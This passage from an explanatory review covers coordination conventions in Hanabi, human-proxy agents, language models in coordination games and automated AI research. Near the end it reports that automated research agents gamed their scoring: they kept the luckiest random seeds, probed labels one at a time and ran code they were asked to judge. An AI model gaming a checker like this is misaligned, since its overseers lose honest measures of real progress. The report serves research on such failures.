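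Playing repeatedly with the same person could change how the agents rank. An agent that always delivers soup by the same route gets in a person's way at first but becomes predictable within an hour. Someone who learned all its habits might do as well with it as its own copies do, and a more flexible agent might lose its advantage. But an agent that adapts could instead increase its advantage as it learned about one person. Results from rotating partners are a poor guide to either outcome, because the students who chose numbers for money behaved very differently when they kept the same partner than when partners changed each round.

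In Hu and colleagues' second trial, expert players alternated between piKL3 and the baseline for up to 20 games in total, knowing which agent they had each time and earning $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 ± 0.52 points with piKL3 over 113 games and 21.21 ± 0.59 with the baseline over 111. They reached the maximum score of 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the baseline. These results hint at an advantage for piKL3, but neither difference quite reached the usual standard of significance (p = 0.097 for the average score and p = 0.058 for the share of perfect games).

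Experts in the first trial had averaged only 19.29 and 16.93 points in their single games with the same agents. Some of the rise, which was larger with the weaker agent, may come from players learning the agents' habits. Neither agent was designed to learn between games, so any such adaptation had to come from the people. But the players in the second trial also knew they were playing with an AI, had more to gain from a high score and may have been stronger to begin with.

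Paid strangers also lack much of what people normally use to build conventions. Hu and colleagues note that advanced Hanabi players mostly play with people they know, so that they can discuss their games afterwards and improve their strategies together. The trial platform had chat and replays switched off, which kept the agents' identities hidden but also prevented partners from agreeing on what a hint should mean next time.

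## What records of human Hanabi games show about conventions

Many regular Hanabi players agree in advance on what hints mean. On the website Hanab.live, a community called the H-Group publishes a set of conventions and teaches it to new players. The site keeps public records of its games, which researchers can use to study how people play with partners who know the same conventions.

### Conventions that players have written down

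Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, print a version of the basic H-Group rules. Players add each new card at the left of their hand. The rightmost card that no hint has touched is the *chop*, which its owner will discard next if forced to discard. Several other rules build on this:

- A hint that misses the chop means "play this card", either now or once the card before it is on the table.
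- A hint that touches the chop may mean the same, or it may be a warning to keep a valuable card, such as a 5. The receiver has to work out which.
- A hint that touches several new cards is about only one of them. This is the chop if the hint touches it, and otherwise the leftmost new card.

The *finesse* is the most elaborate of the basic rules. Suppose nobody has played a red card yet, and Alice gives Carol a hint that means "play this card" about a red 2. Ben, whose turn comes before Carol's, can see that the 2 isn't playable yet. He concludes that he must be holding the red 1 and that, by convention, it is his leftmost unhinted card. He plays it without having received a hint, and Carol can then play her 2. Another community could have agreed on the rightmost card, and a player who didn't know the convention would probably not have played anything in Ben's place.

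### The convention gap

When a score drops after partners are swapped, it shows that they relied on some convention, but not which one or when they used it. Fukushima and colleagues look at individual plays instead. For each card that someone plays, they calculate the probability that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The *convention gap* is the average predicted failure rate minus the observed one. If pᵢ is the predicted probability for play *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if the play fails and 0 if it succeeds, then over N plays

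gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ.

In their worked example, a player knows from hints that one card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The hints don't cover the player's other cards, which the player drew later.

| Possible card | Copies not yet seen | Playable now? |
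|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the card fails with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. If people played 100 cards in positions like this and only 10 failed, the observed failure rate would be 52.5 percentage points lower. When hints also restrict the other cards in the hand, the probability depends on the whole hand. For example, if another card must be the last unseen red 2, this one cannot be.

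Suppose a partner picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour. The player learns only which cards have that colour, so every deal that fits the record is equally likely and the predicted probability of failure is correct. Whichever card the player chooses, the predicted and observed failure rates will match in the long run. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap between them tends to zero if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey only their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has revealed. In a simulation of about 2 million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

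If the shuffle is fair and players use only the game record, a positive gap therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not that the two players shared a convention. A partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a gap. In one simulation where the other player played the hinted card, the gap reached 15.5 percentage points. In online games between people, chat or a revealing pause could also widen the gap.

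### People with people and people with programs

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to three kinds of two-player games. For human pairs, they took the 1,500 most recent games on Hanab.live in February 2026 and removed unfinished games and suspected bots, which left 425 games with 155 players. For people playing with programs, they used 2,040 games from a 2017 study with 228 participants. They also simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based agents.

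| Players | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap (percentage points) | Plays certain to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | 42% |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | 35% |
| Rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | 82% |

Judged by the literal content of the hints, the human pairs took considerable risks, yet few of their plays failed. On the same turns, the card with the lowest predicted risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card they played. This suggests that they knew more about their cards than they could have learned from the literal content of the hints.

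The result for the rule-based agents is harder to interpret because most of their plays were already certain to succeed. A certain play has a predicted failure rate of zero and never fails, so it adds nothing to the gap, however informative the partner's hints are. Four of the seven agents made only such plays. With these plays excluded, the gaps were +45.2 for human pairs, +25.2 for people with AI partners and −3.5 for the agents. The agents' figure depends heavily on one deliberately reckless agent, so the near-zero gap doesn't show that programs in general convey nothing through their choice of hints.

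The human pairs are not typical Hanabi players either. They come from a site whose community publishes its conventions, so Fukushima and colleagues expect the pairs' gap to be near the upper end for human play. The groups also played on different platforms, which may explain some of the difference between them.

Comparing the AI partners within the 2017 study avoids most of these problems because the study assigned a partner at random for every game. Two of the programs, Full and Intentional, chose hints to get the person to take particular actions. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without reasoning about intentions.

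| AI partner | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

People took similar risks with all three programs but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Two participants made over half of the plays, but the difference does not depend on them. Among people who had played with both kinds of partner, the gap was 16 to 20 percentage points larger with Full or Intentional than with Outer. When a person played a card right after a hint, the play failed about 8% of the time if the hint came from Full or Intentional, compared with 31% if it came from Outer. Full and Intentional shared no community handbook with these players, so people can benefit from a partner's choices without having learned its conventions, provided the partner hints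 in a way they naturally understand.

Plays of cards that no hint had touched show the risk of relying on this. In human pairs, 22% of these plays failed, compared with the 69% predicted from the count of unseen cards. With AI partners, 84% failed, compared with a predicted 72%. One likely reason is that these programs tended to hint at playable cards, so a card they had not hinted at was less likely to be playable than the count implied.

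### Where trained agents differ from people

Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning provide a check on the measure, because level 1 agents learn to read hints literally and agents at each later level read more into them. Fukushima and colleagues found that the gap between predicted and observed failure rates rose from +1.6 percentage points at level 1 to +12.4, +16.9, +19.9 and +21.7 at levels 2 to 5. From level 1 to level 5, the predicted rate tripled from 7.8% to 24.1%, while the observed rate fell from 6.3% to 2.4%. These figures come from one trained agent per level, but Fukushima and Puphal found the same order from level 2 to level 5 in all five available sets of agents.

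Three-quarters of level 5's gap comes from cards played immediately after a colour hint, which by convention means that the hinted card is playable. Based on the hints' literal content alone, 41% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. When level 5 plays with level 1, which doesn't follow this convention, 13.3% fail. Although level 5 is the stronger player, the pair averages 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself, which reads hints the same way.

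People use colour hints in much the same way, and their gap on these plays is almost identical to level 5's. The main difference is in plays that follow a hint about a different card, as in a finesse. With two players, the partner who receives the hint holds both cards. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint about another card. These plays had a predicted failure rate of 70%, but only 6% failed. Level 5 hardly ever makes such a play. Since each level builds on the one below, a meaning absent from the lower levels may have no way to develop in the higher ones.

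The gap does not measure skill or the value of a convention. The human pairs have a larger gap than level 5, but they average 18.5 points a game and level 5 averages 24.2. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, its score fell by 2 points, but it made many of the same plays a turn later. Blocking eight kinds of play one at a time reduced the score by a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together reduced it by 1.84. Conventions can partly replace one another, so how much the score falls without one depends on which others remain.

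In 1,858 games from a separate collection, the gap was +27.6, with a very similar pattern across situations. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but both sets of games come from the same website and community, so they don't show that other people play this way.

### Building a stand-in for human players

That second collection comes from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues created to make tests of human-compatible agents cheaper and easier to repeat. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab.live, all by players using H-Group conventions. From these they built four human proxies, two for each number of players, in two steps:

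1. **Imitation.** A network learned to predict each player's next move from what that player had seen so far in the game.
2. **Self-play with a penalty.** The network then played with its copies to improve its score, with a penalty for departing from the imitation model.

In three-player games, the two models trained only by imitation lost all three lives in 76% and 66% of games when playing with copies of themselves. After self-play training, this happened in fewer than 1% of games, and average scores rose to about 21 with three players and 23 with two.

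Self-play might have replaced the human conventions with private ones, so Dizdarević and colleagues checked for this. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in unseen games, compared with 66% and 71% for the imitation models they started from. The three-player proxies predicted about 44%. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. They also cooperated well with the imitation models. In one game the researchers examined move by move, the proxies followed the H-Group conventions in 88% of moves, and most of the lapses looked like confusion between conventions.

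A further experiment varied the strength of the penalty in self-play. Each run started from the same imitation model, which predicted 67% of human moves. With no penalty, the agent improved its self-play score but predicted only 33% of human moves and cooperated poorly with the model it had started from. As in Diplomacy, starting from human play was not enough to keep the agent close to it. With a moderate penalty, the agent predicted 61% of human moves and reached the highest self-play score, 23.42.

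### How other agents score with the proxies

The organisers keep the proxies private so that nobody can train an agent against them. They released 3,079 games for training, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. According to the AH2AC2 challenge's blog post, the small number is meant to encourage methods that need little human data. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single evaluation of 1,000 games for each number of players.

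The initial leaderboard consists of the organisers' own baselines. The table gives average scores under strict scoring.

| Agent | Human data used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitation model | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
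| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | Written rules | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None specific to Hanabi | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation only | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Proxies with each other | Full collection | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-Belief Learning used no human games and still did best with two players, so a method designed for coordination between machines can also work with a partner that plays like people. Its advantage over the best response depends on the limited data. When the organisers trained a best response with an imitation model based on the full collection of human games, it scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies score with each other. Fictitious Co-Play, which had worked well with people in Overcooked, did much worse here. The organisers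 trained it only once, but the result fits the doubts about using half-trained agents as partners.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. Adding the basic H-Group rules to its instructions nearly doubled its two-player score, but at least half of its games still ended in zero. With three players, the rules made almost no difference. Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games in each setting, and scores swung between zero and about 20, so each average could easily be off by a point or two. The model's narrow lead with three players is therefore weak evidence that it was the best agent. The game rules they print for the model also swap two numbers, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives, which may have affected its play. The test shows that a model can be given the conventions and still fail to use them reliably, but it is weak evidence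 about what newer models can do.

### What a proxy can and cannot replace

A proxy gives every entrant the same partner and can play as many games as needed. In the Hanabi trial with 56 people, each agent's average score had a standard error of about 1.3 points. With 1,000 games of similar variability, it would be about 0.3. This makes proxies useful for comparing many agents and ruling out those that cannot handle ordinary human conventions. But the extra precision applies only to how well an agent plays with two particular networks, because the additional games don't sample different people.

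The data also come from a narrow group of players, who know the H-Group conventions and average about 23 points. An agent that plays well with the proxies might therefore play badly with beginners, as the experts in the live trial did.

Even for this community, a proxy may miss important conventions. Fukushima and Puphal report that models trained to imitate human play kept the conventions that people share with Off-Belief agents but lost distinctively human ones, such as playing one card after a hint about another. Such plays make up only about 2% of all plays in the released two-player games, so a proxy could handle them badly and still predict human moves accurately overall and give hints about as often as people do.

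The proxies respond to their partner's earlier actions in a game, but they don't learn from one game to the next, and they can't tire of a partner or stop playing. Dizdarević and colleagues leave direct play between people and the proxies to future work. The most informative trial would have the same people also play with several of the baseline agents, to test whether the agents that score highest with the proxies also score highest with people.

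## Language models in coordination games

A human proxy for Hanabi learns its conventions from the games of one community. A language model learns from a much wider range of human behaviour, since its training text describes how people drive, arrange to meet, share work and play games. Models from different companies learn from similar text, so unlike agents trained from scratch, they may share many human conventions before they play together. Even an imperfect shared habit would help, because two models that both tend to choose the usual human option agree more often than agents that each settled on an option by chance.

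It is unclear whether a language model keeps the human conventions it learned from text when it is trained further. Developers often do this training by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. If the results come from games among copies of the model, a private code scores as well as a human convention. Self-play without a penalty moved the Hanabi imitation model described above away from human play. That model was a small network built for one game, so a language model may or may not keep human habits better than it did.

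### Seventeen models play Hanabi

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. A separate instance of the same model filled every seat, and each team size played ten fixed deals. They used partial scoring, so a team that lost all three lives kept its points. They also varied how much help the models got:

- **Watson** gives the current position and what the hints have directly established about each card.
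- **Sherlock** adds a list of the colours and ranks each card could still have, general strategy advice, and an instruction to work out probabilities before moving.
- **Mycroft** removes the lists. The model has to keep its own notes on what every player knows, and it gets them back on its next turn.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points, and other models less than 10. With the Sherlock prompt, xAI's Grok-3-mini scored highest with three players (18.0) and four (17.4). OpenAI's o3 beat it by half a point with two players, and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by 0.2 with five. Scores tended to fall as teams grew. The best models scored about the same as the lower quartile of 80,699 human games logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

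DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, but scored 5.43 with the human proxies. The tests with proxies used strict scoring, which could account for most of the difference.

### A stronger player in a weaker team

To test cross-play, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in a team otherwise made up of OpenAI's o4-mini. With the Mycroft prompt, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player games, replacing one o4-mini with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points.

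This result is very different from that of the SAD agents, whose scores collapsed when they played with each other. But it covers only one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary. It has at least two possible explanations. The models may share conventions learned from human text. Or they may both play cautiously and read hints literally, like first-level Off-Belief agents, in which case they have no private code that a new partner would fail to understand.

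Several details favour the second explanation. First-level Off-Belief agents average about 20.9 points with two players under strict scoring. The best language models scored lower, even under more generous scoring, so conventions are not needed to explain their scores. Grok-3-mini also rarely lost lives.

Another experiment, by Ramesh and colleagues, tested more directly whether the models could read intentions. Each player had several helpers, one of which had to infer from earlier moves what the player's teammates meant. Two-player games with this helper produced one score of 23 and a few below 10, so the researchers removed it. Players who shared reliable conventions should have gained more consistently from such guesses.

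However, poor memory may hide some shared knowledge. When the models had to keep their own notes, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7 points compared with Sherlock, and o3 lost about 1.2. A player who has forgotten which card a hint touched can't follow even a familiar convention about it. The convention gap would be a better test than the score, and it could be calculated from the 1,520 game records that Ramesh and colleagues have released.

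### Copies that cannot communicate

Hanabi mixes coordination with memory and card counting. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, removed most of these other difficulties by using games with a single simultaneous move. Two copies of a model were given a payoff table with two to ten options per player. Each was told that the other player was the same model, but they could not communicate. The researchers tested 13 models in about 53,000 trials, including larger team games.

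They scored each pair by its total payoff, *a*. Let N be the total at the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best total in the table and W the worst. The score is

(a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N) / (N − W) otherwise.

In the Bach or Stravinsky game, N is 2.4, because each friend averages 1.2 when both choose at random in the equilibrium proportions. O is 5 and W is 0, so scores range from −1 for a pair that never meets to 1 for a pair that always meets. N is a low benchmark, since a pair can beat it by reaching one of the game's better equilibria.

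Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included battle of the sexes. The number of moves made little difference.

The 11 smaller open-weight models did much worse in games where both players gain by choosing different moves, and several scored below −0.5. Two copies that reason identically tend to choose the same move, which helps drivers pass on a narrow road but hurts at a crossing where one of them must stop. In battle of the sexes, the same reasoning can lead each copy to choose its own favourite, so they don't meet. Google's small Gemma 4 model scored −0.88 in that game. With the payoffs above, that score would mean the two copies met only about 6% of the time.

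The two larger models avoided this trap, but the paper doesn't establish how. The experiment labeled the copies Player 1 and Player 2, and if the models could see those numbers, they may have used them to coordinate, as drivers use a traffic light.

Team games, with four to six agents, were harder. Sinishaw and colleagues ran them with only the open-weight models because the other two models cost too much. With two moves per agent, Gemma 4 had the best score in the team coordination game, 0.13. With three moves, its score fell to −0.12.

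All these scores come from self-play. They show that some models can predict a copy of themselves without practice, which is useful to a company that runs many copies of one model. An unfamiliar partner may reason differently, and an agent usually won't know what its partner is. Some of the games may also have needed no convention. Sinishaw and colleagues chose payoffs that rarely tie, so two copies could sometimes coordinate by picking the outcome with the largest payoffs.

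### Different models over fifty rounds

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) paired different models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all older and open-weight, played four games for 50 rounds each. Each model played with a copy of itself and with each of the other three, in both player positions.

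One of the games was the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, both with copies of themselves and with each other, even when they came from different companies. Copies of the smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected against each other, and every pairing of Llama-3-8B with a larger model ended in mutual defection. These mixed pairs did about as badly as two copies of Llama-3-8B, whereas mixed pairs in Hanabi had scored between the two models' self-play scores.

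Battle of the sexes tests equilibrium selection more directly. One player preferred to meet at the opera and the other at the football. In 11 of the 12 pairings of different models, the models mostly or always chose the opera, which the first player preferred. Opera was also the first option in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the models favoured the first player's preference or the option listed first.

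Either rule works as a convention, and these models shared one without having trained together. But their agreement depended on a prompt that gave both players the same seats and the same list of options. Two companies that wrote their own prompts might list the options in different orders, and players who each chose the first option would then go to different places. Reasoning also weakened the agreement in some cases, because the second player began to press for football.

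### How much depends on the words

A model trained on human text may learn how people behave in a situation, or only which answers usually go with certain words. To distinguish these possibilities, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt but kept the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often the first player cooperated with a copy of itself.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
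|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, moves still called Cooperate and Defect | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, moves called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' perfect cooperation depended on the labels. Llama-3-8B had apparently learned to defect in a game called the prisoner's dilemma, and it no longer defected reliably without the name. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

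The researchers also estimated Llama-3-8B's probability of cooperating after each of its 32 layers, the successive stages of its computation. Defection was more likely through the first 24 layers, then the probability of cooperating rose to 95% near the end before falling to 39% at the last layer. When the actions were labelled Circle and Square, this late swing disappeared. They report that the effect exists before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so it probably comes from the text the model was first trained on.

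This supports part of the hypothesis. Models from two companies had learned the same response to the same words, and this helped them cooperate when they first met. But a partner who described the same situation in different words could not have relied on that response.

### Cooperation differs between developers

The dependence on labels may be weaker in newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that some cooperated often, even though the moves were labeled with neutral letters such as J and F.

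The models coordinated about equally well, at rates between 62% and 85%, with no clear difference between developers. This measure is rough because one of its six games was matching pennies, where one player wants to avoid a match. Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

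| Model | Overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

The overall rates are not strictly comparable. Nine of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies such as copying the opponent's last move, with one trial per combination. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. A model that usually returns cooperation will look more cooperative if its opponents do the same. The second and third columns partly correct for this, and the difference is still very large.

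Affonso did not pair Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5 Nano, but their usual play suggests how a game between them would go. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperates in the first round, GPT-5 Nano defects, and Claude Opus 4.6 then stops cooperating. With the payoffs above, each would earn about 1 point a round, whereas two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could each earn close to 3 for most of the game.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. A partner who judged it by the first nine rounds would be wrong about the last. A player who knows only that another agent is a capable language model therefore has little basis for deciding whether to rely on its cooperation.

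### Reaching an equilibrium by learning

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn what to expect. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain conditions such agents eventually play close to an equilibrium. "Zero-shot" here means without extra training, whereas in zero-shot coordination it refers to a first meeting.

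Each agent in the proof keeps a list of strategies its opponent might be following and updates the probability of each after every round. It draws one strategy from the list according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang uses this rule because language models seem to sample a plausible hypothesis and act on it, instead of calculating the best response to all the possibilities at once.

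Sampling has a cost, but the cost shrinks as the agent learns. If pₖ is the probability the agent gives to strategy *k*, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, its expected loss compared with a full best response is at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

which is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the limit is 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

The main result for this rule needs several assumptions:

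- The opponent's real strategy is on the agent's list, with a probability above zero.
- The history of play eventually rules out any listed strategy that would call for a different response.
- Everyone sees all the moves, and each agent carries out the plan it selects.
- The game is not one of a class that Kang excludes, such as rock-paper-scissors.

Then, for any margin of error, play almost surely reaches a round after which it stays within that margin of an equilibrium of the remaining game. Kang extends the result to agents that have to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

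The experiments used two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes. Each setting had 20 matches. A match lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang compared the model's immediate answers with two slower procedures. In one, the model predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. In the other, the model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a fixed list, and a program simulated possible replies and chose the best.

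The theory predicts that looking one move ahead is enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round. Lasting cooperation in a game like the prisoner's dilemma should require looking further ahead, because it depends on later rewards and punishments. Kang reports that the simulations confirm both predictions. But the prediction about cooperation applies only once the obstacles to agreeing on an equilibrium have been reduced. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In battle of the sexes, for example, they could always choose one option, always choose the other, or take turns.

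### Why 200 rounds do not solve the first meeting

In the first round, an agent has no record of its partner and has to rely on its initial probabilities. If two drivers begin on opposite sides and take ten rounds to agree, they average 0.95 over 200 rounds, but they would score 0 if they met only once. The theorem allows any finite number of bad rounds at the start.

Many tasks leave little room for early mistakes. A typical game of Hanabi between language models lasts about 60 turns, and three failed plays end it. In the experiments with people and agents described earlier, a partner often stayed for only a minute.

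Learning to coordinate with one partner may not help with the next. If two agents have learned to take turns choosing the concert, a newcomer who always goes to Bach still has to learn to coordinate with each of them from scratch. The assumption that a partner's strategy is on the list agents guess from is also easier to satisfy with copies, because the same designer can write both the strategies and the list. A stranger may be following a strategy that isn't on the list.

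A language model's advantage at a first meeting would therefore have to come from good starting expectations. Human text could supply them, as long as later training doesn't replace them with habits that only the model's copies share.

### What later training does to human habits

In Affonso's results, cooperation rates varied widely between models. The rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash among Google's Flash models. All four played the same kinds of opponents, so the earlier objection about comparability does not apply.

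These changes do not show that self-play was responsible, because new models also differ in their data, size and other training, and the shifts went in opposite directions. A tendency to cooperate is also different from the ability to identify a convention, so a model could act more selfishly and still correctly identify which side of the road people drive on.

Ramesh and colleagues came closer to a controlled test when they trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points with the Sherlock prompt, and it also improved at a cooperative number-guessing game. But its rewards came from another language model's ratings of possible moves in recorded games, so copies of the model had no chance to develop a code with each other. The researchers suggest training it further with self-play.

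None of the five studies in this section trained a language model by self-play and compared its conventions before and after. Researchers could start with the model from that Hanabi study, train several copies by self-play with different random seeds, and pair them with each other, with the original model and with the human proxies. If the copies' self-play scores rose while their scores with the original model fell, the copies would probably have replaced shared conventions with private ones. Repeating the training with a penalty for departing from the original model would show whether this remedy, which worked in Diplomacy, also works here.

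## Research as a game with shared conventions

A developer could train a language model to do research through self-play. One copy proposes an idea or writes a paper, another copy reviews it, and training reinforces whatever earned a good review. The review serves the same purpose as the score in Hanabi, and as in Hanabi, a high score among copies may not predict how well the model does with other partners or reviewers.

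### The argument and where it comes from

The argument has four steps:

1. The value of a result depends partly on whether other researchers understand it, trust it and build on it.
2. Researchers in a field therefore share open problems, benchmarks, notation and standards of proof.
3. Some of these are conventions, and others would have worked as well if everyone had adopted them.
4. AI researchers that earn rewards only from AI reviewers could settle on conventions that suit each other and that people cannot use.

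The first two steps are familiar from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science rests on shared examples of good work, which teach its members what counts as a problem and as a solution. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about value in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They treat a field's long-run use of a paper as the field's judgment of it, and cite David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

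The third step applies Lewis's theory of convention to research. The fourth is an inference from games such as Hanabi and Diplomacy, and the evidence for it is indirect because none of the studies in this section trains AI researchers and AI reviewers together from scratch.

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a result produced under standard S is worth

q_S + b × n_S,

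where q_S is what the result contributes by itself, n_S is the number of other researchers who use the same standard, and b is the value added by each of them. If b is zero, research is a single-player problem. If b is large compared with any difference in q, choosing a standard is like choosing a side of the road. The size of b probably differs between getting a result right, choosing a problem and persuading a field.

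### Getting a result right

Much of science has a check that no group of reviewers can overrule. Whether a drug cures an infection doesn't depend on what reviewers think, and a proof checker accepts the same proofs whoever wrote them. A counterexample refutes a false theorem even if two AI systems agree that the theorem is true. An agent that trains against such a check has no partner whose habits it could come to depend on, so it avoids the problem that self-play has in cooperative games.

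Agents already do well on research problems of this kind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested this on a problem with a numerical score: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. If w is the weak model's accuracy and s is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels, a method that reaches accuracy *a* scores

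(a − w) / (s − w).

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and the best scored 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. They changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to find the correct label. When the task was to judge whether code was correct, they ran it. These tricks differ from a private convention because each would work for an agent acting alone, but they show that a checker gives no protection for anything it doesn't measure. When the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. A trial of a leading method with a much larger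 model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the check harder to exploit. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Each attempt had to improve several benchmarks, because the score was a geometric mean and fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents. On all ten problems, the agents' leading method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalise.

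For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour and the people closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results, while the people could not, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result is still good evidence that agents can make progress on a scored problem without copying human researchers.

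Other people's choices still matter here, because someone first had to decide that these ten behaviours were worth reducing and that these benchmarks were acceptable measures of them. Another group might have chosen different benchmarks and ranked the same methods differently. The checker can only determine which method scores higher, so people still have to judge whether the score is worth caring about.

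### Choosing a problem

Unlike players in the driving game, who all gain by doing the same thing, researchers often gain by working on different things. Philosophers of science have studied how a field might bring this about.

Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) considers a field with two approaches to the same problem. If every scientist takes the more promising approach, nobody tries the other, although the field would be more likely to succeed if some did. Kitcher argues that a desire for credit can correct this, because a scientist who joins a less crowded approach has fewer rivals to share the credit with.

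Suppose ten researchers can try approach A, which has a 60% chance of working, or approach B, which has a 30% chance. One person is enough to find out whether an approach works, and the two chances are independent. If all ten choose A, the field succeeds 60% of the time. If at least one researcher tries each approach, it succeeds 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% of the time.

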